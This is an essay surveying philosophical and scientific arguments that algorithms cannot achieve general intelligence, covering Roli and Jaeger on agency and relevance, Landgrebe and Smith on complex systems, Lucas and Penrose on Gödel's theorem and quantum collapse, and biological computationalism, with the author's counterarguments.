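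*Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes a similar objection about language, arguing that language models can't keep learning as they go because the symbols they can process depend on their architecture. A language model does have a fixed stock of word pieces, but a user can spell out an invented word with them and explain what it means, and the model can use the word in its next reply. The model may not remember the word in a later conversation, but that is a limit on its memory rather than on the concepts it can represent.

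Roli and colleagues also offer some evidence from computer simulations of evolution. In a program called Avida, digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. Some become predators or parasites, but such simulations have always eventually stopped getting more complex. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the fixed categories each simulation starts with. They may be right, but the simulated worlds are also tiny compared with the Earth, where evolution has had billions of years and far more organisms.

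### Listing every use and finding one

Even if nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, a program might still find some of them. Similarly, Gödel's work implies that no algorithm can list all the true statements about whole numbers without also listing false ones, yet programs regularly prove true statements about them, including some that nobody had proved before. To find a new use for an object, a program needs a way to produce candidates and a way to tell when one works. Success is sometimes easy to recognise, as when the object is used to crack a coconut.

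Roli and colleagues have a better argument about how long the search would take. Opening the coconut may require several steps, none of which looks like progress until the last one succeeds. The robot would then have to rely on "blind luck". If it had 100 possible actions at each of five steps, there would be 10 billion possible sequences, and trying them all at one a minute would take about 19,000 years. If it could tell after each step whether it had chosen correctly, it would need at most 500 attempts, which would take a little over eight hours at the same rate.

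A machine therefore needs clues, but so do people. Someone who knew nothing about weight, hardness or shells would also search at random. Most people know from experience that a hard corner concentrates a blow, so they know where to start. A machine that has learned the same thing can start there too. The difficulty of blind search is a good reason to give machines experience or knowledge, but it doesn't show that machines can't use them.

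Roli and colleagues think human insight is not algorithmic. They cite the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, then moving on to the next dark room. His description doesn't support their claim, because people can't tell from how an idea feels whether an algorithm in the brain produced it.

They also consider the objection that AI systems often surprise us. They reply that a chess program may play a move no human expected, but the move still follows from its rules, and we are surprised only because we can't calculate as far. This is correct, but it also means that an agent's ability to surprise us is no evidence that it isn't following an algorithm, even when the agent is a person.

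### Why nothing matters to a machine

Roli and colleagues also argue that whether something is an opportunity depends on what an agent is trying to do, and that only living things have goals of their own. They base the second claim on autopoiesis, the way a living thing continually makes, maintains and repairs itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the idea in the 1970s.

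Autopoiesis requires organizational closure, which means that each process that keeps an organism going depends on other processes inside it and helps to sustain others in turn. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses a single cell as an example. The cell's metabolism produces chains of molecules that fold into working proteins only if the fluid in the cell has the right composition. Some of these proteins sit in the cell's membrane and control what passes in and out, which maintains the fluid's composition. Others are enzymes, which keep the metabolism running. The cell is closed in the sense that it makes and maintains its own working parts, but it still takes in food and energy from outside.

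If this process stops, the cell dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison. Jaeger says the bacterium has a goal of its own, which is to keep itself alive, though he does not think it is conscious or intends anything. A computer program has nothing comparable. Someone can store it, erase it and reload it years later without affecting how well it works. Jaeger concludes that a program can't want or need anything, and that its goals always come from someone else.

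This is a real difference between organisms and today's computers, but it doesn't explain why a computer couldn't find a new use for an engine block. The robot in the example already has the goal of opening a coconut. The block's hard corner is relevant to that goal and its colour is not, no matter who wants the coconut open. An employee can likewise find an ingenious solution to a problem that only the boss cares about.

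Jaeger's definition of general intelligence makes independent goals more important. He adopts the researcher Herbert Roitblat's list of seven abilities, including "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". A machine that could do anything people asked but never chose its own aims would lack general intelligence by that definition, though it might have a great deal by a definition based on results, such as Legg and Hutter's.

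Some machines choose their own aims in a limited sense. *From Text to Life* (2024) describes proposals for artificial agents that set themselves goals out of curiosity, or to gain more influence over their surroundings. Roli and colleagues reply that designers still choose and impose even a general-purpose reward of this kind. But children don't choose to be curious either. Natural selection gave them that tendency, just as it gave the bacterium its attraction to sugar. Unlike natural selection, a designer has purposes, but it is hard to see how this difference could affect what the resulting agent can do.

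One can accept much of this account of life without predicting that machines will perform badly. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks" and deny that it is an autonomous agent, but they think it can carry out tasks that have a purpose for the people who set them.

### Relevance and the frame problem

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop the argument about needs into a theory of how organisms deal with an unfamiliar world. Relevance realization, a term they take from earlier work by the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, is the process by which an agent picks out what matters in a situation. They also borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because its rules define every move, even though the number of possible games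 is astronomical. Everyday life is a large world, in which information is patchy or misleading and it may not even be clear what the problem is.

AI researchers call part of this difficulty the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts that it began as the technical question of how a program could deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett broadened it with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. One version of the robot works out every consequence of its plan, including that the walls will stay the same colour, and is still calculating when the bomb goes off. Its designers then build a robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still identifying thousands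 of consequences to ignore when its own bomb goes off.

Jaeger and colleagues think no algorithm can escape this trap completely. To solve a problem, an algorithm needs a defined set of possibilities to search. Choosing that set is another problem, which requires another set of possibilities, and so on without end. Since organisms do pick out what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms can't be using an algorithm to do it.

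The series is endless only if the system has to work out at every stage what to consider next. A bacterium doesn't do this. It has receptors for certain chemicals, and Jaeger and colleagues explain its responses as "evolved habits", the result of trial and error over countless generations. Training can do something similar for an artificial neural network by strengthening some connections and weakening others until certain features of the input have a large effect and others have almost none. The network then doesn't have to decide whether to ignore the colour of the walls. Jaeger and colleagues object that people supply the target for this training. That may show that the network's goals are not its own, but it doesn't show that the series is endless.

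In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, Jaeger said that AI had made "absolutely zero progress" on the frame problem since the 1950s. This is hard to believe, because AI systems can translate a program of 500,000 lines, and to do so they have to work out which parts of it matter for each change. *Realize What Matters* (2026) even draws on the theory of relevance realization for computational principles for organising large amounts of information. Jaeger and colleagues could call the result an imitation, because they accept that algorithms can partly mimic the process. But if the imitation can be this good, we can no longer use the theory to predict which tasks machines will fail at.

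Roli and colleagues regard one objection to their argument as "quite serious". It is that the argument might have no practical importance, because perhaps nobody could tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by watching what it did. They admit that people are easily fooled. At a museum in San Francisco, a dot of red light moved away whenever visitors tried to touch it, and it was tempting to think it was dodging them on purpose. Roli and colleagues reply that they have better grounds for calling organisms agents, because their theory also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to think that organisms really are agents, but it doesn't identify anything useful that an agent can do and an algorithm can't.

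### Memory and internal history

Roli and colleagues say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, apart from chance. They say an organism's behavior also depends on the "historicity" of its internal organization, meaning that its past has shaped its present make-up, which shapes what it does next.

But almost any program with a memory also depends on its past. Its output y depends on both the current input x and a stored state s, and each input can change that state:

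y = f(x, s), and the new state is g(x, s).

A program that alternates between "yes" and "no" will give different answers to the same question, depending on how many questions came before. A language model has far more internal history. Training has shaped billions of stored numbers, and the conversation so far also affects each reply.

Roli and colleagues could respond that the stored state came from earlier inputs, so inputs still determine everything. But an organism's present state also came from its starting state and everything that has affected it since. If chance makes a difference, a computer can use a source of random numbers.

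The more important difference is that an organism's history changes the body that does the processing. In a cell, genes carry the instructions for making proteins, and some of those proteins form the machinery that reads the genes. Jaeger contrasts this with computers, which keep software and hardware as separate as possible. A program that rewrites its own instructions still can't grow a new processor. This difference matters to whether a computer is alive, but it is less clear why it should matter for intelligence, because learning to do something new requires a change in how a system processes information, and new software can provide that.

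*The Cyborg Myth* (Jaeger, 2026) answers that even a program that rewrites itself has to follow some fixed rules imposed from outside. But the same seems true of a cell, which can't rewrite the laws of chemistry.

### Organisms and the laws of physics

If fixed rules prevented a system from doing anything new, brains would have the same problem as computers, because their particles obey fixed laws. Jaeger accepts that organisms obey the laws of physics and denies that they contain a life force. He argues that these laws limit what an organism can do without determining it. In his view, how its parts interact also depends on history and context, and the organism continually produces new rules for its own behaviour.

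Jaeger supports this with the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who studied organizational closure mathematically. The processes in a living cell depend on each other in a circle, so a description of one has to refer to the others. Jaeger's harmless example is the phrase "the biggest fish in the pond", which identifies a fish by referring to a group that already includes it. Rosen argued that this circularity prevents any formal model from capturing everything an organism might do. Scientists could always extend the model to cover a new behaviour, but they would never finish. Jaeger compares this to Gödel's theorem.

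Circularity alone doesn't prevent a computer from simulating something. In 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues showed that a standard mathematical language for computation could express Rosen's own model of an organism. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge this result but reply that a simulation only refers to itself in symbols, whereas the parts of an organism physically build one another, and that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". This concession is awkward for the argument about AI, because Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman had concluded in 2022 that some behaviour of organisms is not computable, and they needed that conclusion to show that no algorithm could match it.

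A model of an organism's functions could also remain incomplete while a simulation of its physics left nothing important out. The Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a simple fixed rule, shows how this is possible. A computer can run every step exactly, yet enthusiasts have been finding patterns with new functions for more than fifty years, including patterns that copy themselves, and nobody could have listed these functions in advance. Similarly, biologists may never list everything a cell can do, but a sufficiently detailed simulation could still do things that aren't on their list.

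If the laws of physics, together with chance, determine how a brain changes, and if a computer can simulate those laws closely enough, then a simulated brain could improvise as well as a real one. To avoid this conclusion, Jaeger has to say either that something besides those laws moves the particles in a brain, which he denies, or that no computer can simulate the relevant physics. The second claim, if true, would refute the bold variant of the physical Church-Turing thesis. Jaeger and colleagues believe that the thesis is false, but their evidence is Rosen's argument about incomplete models, which the example of an engine block's many uses does not strengthen.

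### Replacing neurons with devices

In *The Cyborg Myth*, Jaeger applies the same reasoning to the thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons with devices, one at a time. He compares it to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced as they rotted. A new plank can do the same job as the old one because the job is easy to specify. But a neuron maintains itself, responds to hormones and many kinds of neighbouring cell, and behaves differently depending on its past. Jaeger argues that nobody can list all its functions, so nobody can be sure that a device performs them all.

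This is a good objection to using the thought experiment as a proof. The thought experiment assumes that a device could do everything relevant that a neuron does, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. But the objection doesn't prove that a replacement would fail. A device would have to reproduce only the functions that matter for thinking, and only about as reliably as neurons do, because brains can cope with the loss of some cells.

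In the interview with Brain Inspired, Jaeger agreed that a person would remain the same, at least for a while, after a few of their neurons were replaced with devices. He is "pretty sure" that replacing more and more of them would eventually fail, partly because the devices couldn't maintain themselves, but he called the point of failure an empirical question. However, having to visit a repair shop for brain maintenance, as he put it, wouldn't make anyone less intelligent between visits.

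Jaeger thinks that minds may exist without flesh, based on "utterly alien chemistries", and he told the podcast that people might one day build a device capable of judgement, though its design would be radically different from that of today's computers. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion to AI based on algorithms, and suggest that it might not apply to robots made from living cells. That prospect worries them, because a machine that really chose its own goals might not share ours and might be impossible to control.

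## The objection that brains are too complex to model mathematically

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith also deny that an algorithm could be intelligent, but their reasons are mathematical. In *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, a reply to Harris, they argue that every AI system is an algorithm, every algorithm is a piece of mathematics, and no mathematics can capture whatever makes an organism intelligent. They conclude that a computer will never have the intelligence of a crow or a rabbit, let alone a person.

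Landgrebe and Smith make the argument at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022 and revised in 2025 with the same core argument. It rests on their claim that nobody will ever have the equations and measurements needed to simulate a brain. Both are strict materialists, and the argument doesn't depend on a soul or a life force.

### Scheler's definition of intelligence

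Landgrebe and Smith complain that Harris never asks what intelligence is, which is unfair because he had defined it in 2015. They take their own definition from the German philosopher Max Scheler, writing in the 1920s. For Scheler, intelligence is an organism's capacity, made possible by its physical make-up, to adapt to new situations. It appears suddenly, in actions that are new to the organism, serve its goals, and don't result from training or trial and error. A crow would show intelligence by opening an unfamiliar latch at the first attempt, but not by pecking at it until it gave way. Humans also have what Landgrebe and Smith call objectifying intelligence, the capacity for abstract thought and planning that lets people live in submarines and outer space.

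This definition excludes much of what people normally call intelligence, including most scientific research, which involves much trial and error. The requirement that experience play no part is also hard to apply. Someone who opens an unfamiliar latch has usually opened other latches. If that experience disqualifies the action, very few human actions are intelligent. If it doesn't, it is unclear why training on similar problems should disqualify a machine.

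### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith divide the world into "logic systems" and complex systems. Logic systems, such as toasters, car radios and the solar system, behave in ways that people can predict from logic and the laws of physics. Organisms are complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties that they think make such systems impossible to model mathematically.

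| Property | What it means | Example or contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | New kinds of parts, and new ways for parts to interact, can appear at any time. | People coin new words. |
| Element-dependent interactions | How parts affect each other depends on what kinds of parts they are, so the system behaves irregularly and never quite repeats itself. | The stock market and the weather do this. |
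| Force overlay | Several forces act at once and may affect each other. | A chocolate éclair tempts a guest who wants to lose weight. |
| Non-ergodicity | Long-run averages are a poor guide to what one system will do. | Gas in a sealed container, by contrast, is ergodic. |
| Drivenness | The system keeps using energy and never settles into a balance. | Plants run on sunlight, and animals run on food. |
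| Context-dependence | Behaviour depends on surroundings that keep changing. | The Moon, by contrast, simply follows gravity. |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later. | Nobody can measure a brain's neurons precisely enough to predict what they will do. |

The list describes organisms fairly well, but it doesn't show that all seven properties matter for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith point out that a computer is also driven, since it constantly gives off heat, and that this doesn't affect what people use it for. Some of the brain's physical complexity may not affect thinking either.

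Some of the properties also make modelling difficult but not impossible. The philosopher Jonathan Simon, in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), gives an example from space flight. Nobody has a general formula for how three or more bodies move under each other's gravity, and their paths can be chaotic. Approximations were still good enough for NASA to collect samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away, and to change the course of another, 160 metres across, by crashing a spacecraft into it. Simon accepts that approximations won't always be good enough, because organisms are much less predictable than asteroids.

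Landgrebe and Smith (2023) accept in *Why machines do not understand* that a machine can partly emulate the human mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather, and they explain the success of machine translation this way. The disagreement is therefore about how much a partial model can do.

### Why averages can mislead

In their latest paper, Landgrebe and Smith rely most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate the difference with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. In each round, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Across many players, the average growth factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5%. But a player who wins half the time has an average growth factor of √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95 per round, a loss of 5%. If everyone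 starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the typical player has about 52 cents, but a few very lucky players raise the expected average to about $13,000.

Training a machine learning system reduces its average error on past examples. That average reliably predicts the error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep producing situations that differ from past ones, and that good results in training therefore don't guarantee good results in new situations.

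Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee, but a system can succeed without one. People also learn from a past that differs from the future. Non-ergodicity by itself doesn't prevent a computer from reproducing a process, either. A few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble, and the typical player in the simulation will lose nearly everything, just as a real one would. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems. That may be true, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why.

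### Whether people master complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith add that the human brain can respond well to such processes without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. Simon reconstructs this part of their case as the "coping argument". Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate and synoptic if it is accurate enough for its purpose and someone could use it to build or emulate the system.

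1. There are complex systems that no computation can model adequately and synoptically.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope if and only if we compute adequate and synoptic models of some of the complex systems around us.
4. Therefore, our brains are not computers.

Simon grants the claim about modelling for the sake of argument and asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people, then we don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters elect con men. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people rely heavily on rules of thumb, which usually work but sometimes fail badly.

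If "cope" means only muddling through like this, we do cope, but a computer might too, because a rule of thumb is usually easy to compute. Packing for both kinds of weather, for example, doesn't require a model of the atmosphere. Simon adds that complexity alone doesn't help anything survive, since hurricanes are complex but short-lived. An organism has to control what goes on inside it, and he thinks computation is the best available explanation of how it could.

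Landgrebe and Smith deny making the coping argument and accept that it has a flaw. But without it, they need another reason to think that dealing with a complex world takes more than computation. Simon's reply puts the burden on his opponents to name an intellectual ability that computation couldn't provide, although it doesn't prove that computation is enough for everything people do.

### Copying one brain and building another

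Simon's "emulation argument" concerns the brain itself:

1. There are complex systems that no computation can model adequately and synoptically.
2. Our brains are such systems.
3. If nobody can model our brains in this way, no computer can emulate them accurately enough for whole brain emulation.
4. If no computer can emulate our brains that accurately, they are not computers.
5. Therefore, our brains are not computers.

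Simon replies that "accurately enough" has two meanings, the first being accurately enough to predict what a particular person will do. He grants that this may be impossible, at least for choices between evenly matched options. But it doesn't follow that the brain isn't a computer. Artificial neural networks run on ordinary computers, yet nobody could predict their behaviour without knowing their exact settings, because making one connection slightly stronger can change a decision and everything that follows.

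"Accurately enough" could also mean accurately enough to produce something of the same kind. A simulated hurricane can behave as hurricanes typically do without following the path of any real one. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation requires only this kind of accuracy, because the emulation only has to reproduce a brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

A simulated mind might still differ from every human mind. Simon compares this to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s. It placed its beats on a coarse grid of time steps, so it couldn't reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. People still made music with it, and hip-hop producers built a style on it. Likewise, someone who thinks an artificial mind would differ from ours has to explain why the difference would make it unintelligent.

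A small calculation shows why predicting a system is harder than building another of the same kind. The logistic map is a rule for turning one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

x → 4x(1 − x)

Repeatedly replacing a number x with 4x(1 − x), starting from 0.3, gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.994, then about 0.022. A second sequence that starts from 0.3000000001 differs at first by one ten-billionth, but the gap roughly doubles at each step, on average. Since 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, after about 33 steps one sequence is no longer any help in predicting the other. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps. Forecasting the hundredth number would require the starting value to about 30 decimal places.

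However, the map's typical behaviour is easy to reproduce. Over a long run from almost any starting value, about 20% of the numbers are below 0.1, about 20% are above 0.9, and about 13% are between 0.4 and 0.6. Because of rounding, the numbers from a computer that keeps 16 digits will stop matching the exact sequence after about 50 steps, but they will still have these proportions.

Forecasting what one person will say next month is like forecasting the hundredth number in a chaotic sequence. Building another system of the same kind requires the right rule and any ordinary starting point. If someone could copy a living person exactly except for one molecule, the copy might soon start making different choices, but it would be no less intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict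 the open world around it. But every living person's brain also follows only one path, and cannot predict the open world either.

The logistic map, although chaotic, is easier to model than a brain because it is ergodic and we know its rule. If we change the 4 in that rule to 3.83, an error of about 4%, the numbers soon settle into a repeating cycle of about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. This sensitivity to the rule is a better argument for Landgrebe and Smith than chaos is, because a modeller with slightly wrong equations might end up with nothing like a brain. However, healthy brains differ in size by far more than 4%, so intelligence must tolerate considerable variation in at least some respects. Laboratory simulations can test which details have to be right.

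### Practical and logical impossibility

The computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks Landgrebe and Smith have confused what nobody can do now with what nobody could ever do. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that they claim a mathematical impossibility and give the halting problem as an example of one. Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

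Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They review the existing mathematical methods and argue that each fails for complex systems. They expect mathematicians to discover new types of models, but they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the revolution needed to model such systems. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith said this revolution would have to be more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

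Rapaport also doubts that general intelligence requires such good models. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement. Any model, including the one in a person's head, has to leave things out, since an animal that tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket could get there.

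Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never asked for perfection. They say nobody can emulate how a foraging parrot deals with a new situation, at any level of exactness, because nobody understands how it does so. This is a better argument, but it assumes that people have to understand an ability before they can build something that has it. Language models are evidence against that, since training has produced programs that write grammatical English even though linguists never wrote down all the rules of English grammar. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right. They think training can only find regular patterns, and that intelligence goes beyond these.

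Some people try to refute this objection with a theorem that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith rightly reply that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, or that intelligent behaviour corresponds to one fixed function. But the limits of training are a question for experiment, and their reply doesn't establish a mathematical impossibility.

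Landgrebe and Smith don't accept test scores as evidence of general intelligence, however. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of repairing real software. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show that machines lack general intelligence either. They predict that tests with constantly renewed problems will show that machines can't cope with anything missing from their training data. But they acknowledge that models have some measurable success on tests designed to prevent memorisation, which is hard to reconcile with that prediction.

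### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

An older argument does claim to prove that a mind can't be a machine. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, bases it on a theorem about formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Lucas argues as follows:

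1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone could write them all down as a formal system. Whatever the machine can establish about arithmetic is provable in that system.
2. For any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that in effect says, "This statement is unprovable in the system."
3. The system can't prove this statement, because a proof would make it false. The statement is therefore true.
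4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true.
5. Therefore a person can do something that the machine can't, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing statement to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new unprovable statement. Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which his opponent proposes a machine and he finds a truth it can't prove.

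The weak step is the claim that a person can see that the statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to check this for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if our minds were such systems, we couldn't prove our own consistency either.

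Lucas discusses this problem and admits that there is no absolute proof of consistency. He replies that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, while people give up a claim when they find that it leads to a contradiction. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. But assuming consistency isn't the same as knowing it. Early set theory, one of his own examples, rested on ideas that seemed obvious, yet it turned out to contain contradictions.

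Turing had already answered an argument of this kind. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes his remark that the argument depends on the machine never making errors, and that "this is not a requirement for intelligence". A machine could make mistakes about arithmetic, notice some of them and correct them, as mathematicians do. A well-known example also makes the supposed human advantage look less impressive. Everyone except Lucas can consistently say that the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but this hardly shows that his mind is inferior to theirs.

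Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) recounts that he thought either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are truths of arithmetic that people can never prove. He believed the mind was superior but didn't claim that his theorem proved this. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find Lucas's argument and Roger Penrose's later versions unconvincing, though they disagree about where the mistake lies.

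Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians don't discover truths by following any algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a false result. They could still be following an algorithm without knowing that it is sound, or without knowing what it is. Penrose's main answer, as described in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), is that the procedures available to mathematicians ought all to be knowable. But people have very little access to what their neurons do, so it would not be surprising if mathematicians couldn't identify the procedure behind their own insights. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) cites the philosopher Peter Koellner, who argues that Penrose's reasoning probably has unresolvable logical problems, even if we grant that mathematicians are sound.

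Even if an argument of this kind succeeded, we would learn little from it about how capable machines can be. Lucas allows that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly every respect. He wants to show that minds and machines are different, and he calls the question the machine cannot answer "niggling" and even trivial.

### Penrose's quantum mechanism

If human insight is non-computable, something in the brain must do what no computer can. Penrose looked for it in quantum physics. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there, but a measurement finds it in only one place. Penrose suggested that gravity makes superpositions collapse without anyone measuring them, after a time of roughly

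τ = ħ/E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics, and E is an energy that depends on how differently mass is distributed in the two states. Heavier objects generally have a larger E and collapse sooner. Penrose conjectured that this collapse is non-computable and that brains use it. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that the collapse happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

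Physicists have since tested a related theory of collapse. Lajos Diósi had independently derived the same collapse time and added a detailed account of how collapse happens, in which random noise constantly jostles all matter. This jostling should make charged particles give off faint radiation. In 2021 researchers reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In about 62 days they recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 they expected from ordinary background radiation. They found no convincing sign of collapse. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a more sensitive search using a liquid-xenon dark-matter detector, which also found no sign of collapse.

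The 2021 Gran Sasso result ruled out Diósi's noise combined with Penrose's estimate of how far the mass of each nucleus is spread out, as Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* Diósi's theory has to treat this mass as slightly spread out, because otherwise E would be infinite. Penrose's method gives a spread of about 5 × 10^−12 metres for germanium, while the Gran Sasso result requires at least 5.4 × 10^−11 metres, about eleven times as much. The xenon detector has since raised the minimum to 4.5 × 10^−10 metres. Some people took the 2021 result to mean that Penrose was wrong, but the experiments don't test his collapse time, since he never specified a process that would produce radiation. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) even proposes a mechanism in the spirit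 of his idea that would produce no radiation. A direct test would mean putting a small object such as a mirror into a superposition and watching it collapse, which is still too difficult.

Penrose's idea about gravity therefore survives, but his explanation of human insight needs more. In Diósi's version the collapse is random, so a computer with a source of random numbers can imitate it. Penrose needs a collapse that is neither random nor computable, and nobody has written down a law for one. He also needs superpositions to last long enough in a warm, wet brain to affect how neurons fire. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the surroundings would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10^−13 seconds, roughly ten billion times faster than a neuron fires. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute his assumptions, and in 2002 they recalculated the time as 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds. They argued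 that ordered water and gel around the microtubules could extend it to 10 to 100 milliseconds. That would be long enough to affect how neurons fire, but it would not make the collapse non-computable.

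## The view that brains compute in a way digital machines do not

Penrose's explanation of human insight requires a law of physics that nobody has formulated. But a brain might differ from a digital computer without new physics, if the way it processes information through ordinary chemistry and electricity depends on the particular material it is made of. People who hold this view can accept Harris's premise that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, but they doubt his further assumption that a digital computer could do the same processing.

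The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defended such a view, which they call biological computationalism, in a paper published online in 2025. They place it between the belief that the right pattern of information processing produces a mind in any material and the belief that a mind requires living tissue.

### Three features of biological computation

Brains mix separate events with continuous change. Each firing of a neuron, or spike, is a separate event, but whether a neuron fires depends on voltages, chemical concentrations and flows of charged atoms that vary smoothly, and every spike alters these in turn. Milinkovic and Aru give several examples in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. Some neurons never spike but pass on a smoothly varying voltage, which can carry more information per second than a series of spikes. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives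 signals, can respond to the order in which the signals arrive. Active neurons also together produce electric fields that make nearby neurons slightly more or less likely to fire, even if no synapse connects them.

Milinkovic and Aru argue that the levels of a brain can't be separated the way software can be separated from hardware. Programmers can use a chip's instructions without thinking about its transistors, and the same program will run on another chip with the same instruction set. In a brain, if the channels that let charged atoms into a neuron change, the neuron responds differently to the same signals, so changing the material changes the computation. "The algorithm is the substrate," as they put it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*. *Biological computation* describes how, in living things generally, computing and physical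 action can happen in the same place at the same time. A Venus flytrap, for example, uses the same leaf to register an insect's touches and to snap shut.

A limited energy supply also shapes how the brain computes. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. Extra sodium channels would let a neuron fire faster, but each spike would use more energy, and some neurons that don't have to fire fast adjust their potassium channels instead. Milinkovic and Aru think energy also explains why the levels are so entangled. Keeping them separate would take too much energy, so the same parts serve several levels at once.

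Much of this description is uncontroversial, and people disagree more about what follows from it. In The NESS's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), the neurologist Steven Novella fully accepts the points about mixed signals and inseparable levels, and notes that the idea of the brain as both hardware and software goes back at least to the 1970s.

### From consciousness to intelligence

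Milinkovic and Aru's conclusion is about consciousness. They write in their abstract, reproduced in New Savanna's *Biological computationalism (why computers won't be conscious)* (2025), that current AI systems are unlikely to replicate conscious processing as it arises in biology. They consider the three features "at best necessary" for consciousness, not sufficient, and allow that a machine made of some other material could have them. On intelligence, they say their argument does not depend on a limit to how capable digital systems can become.

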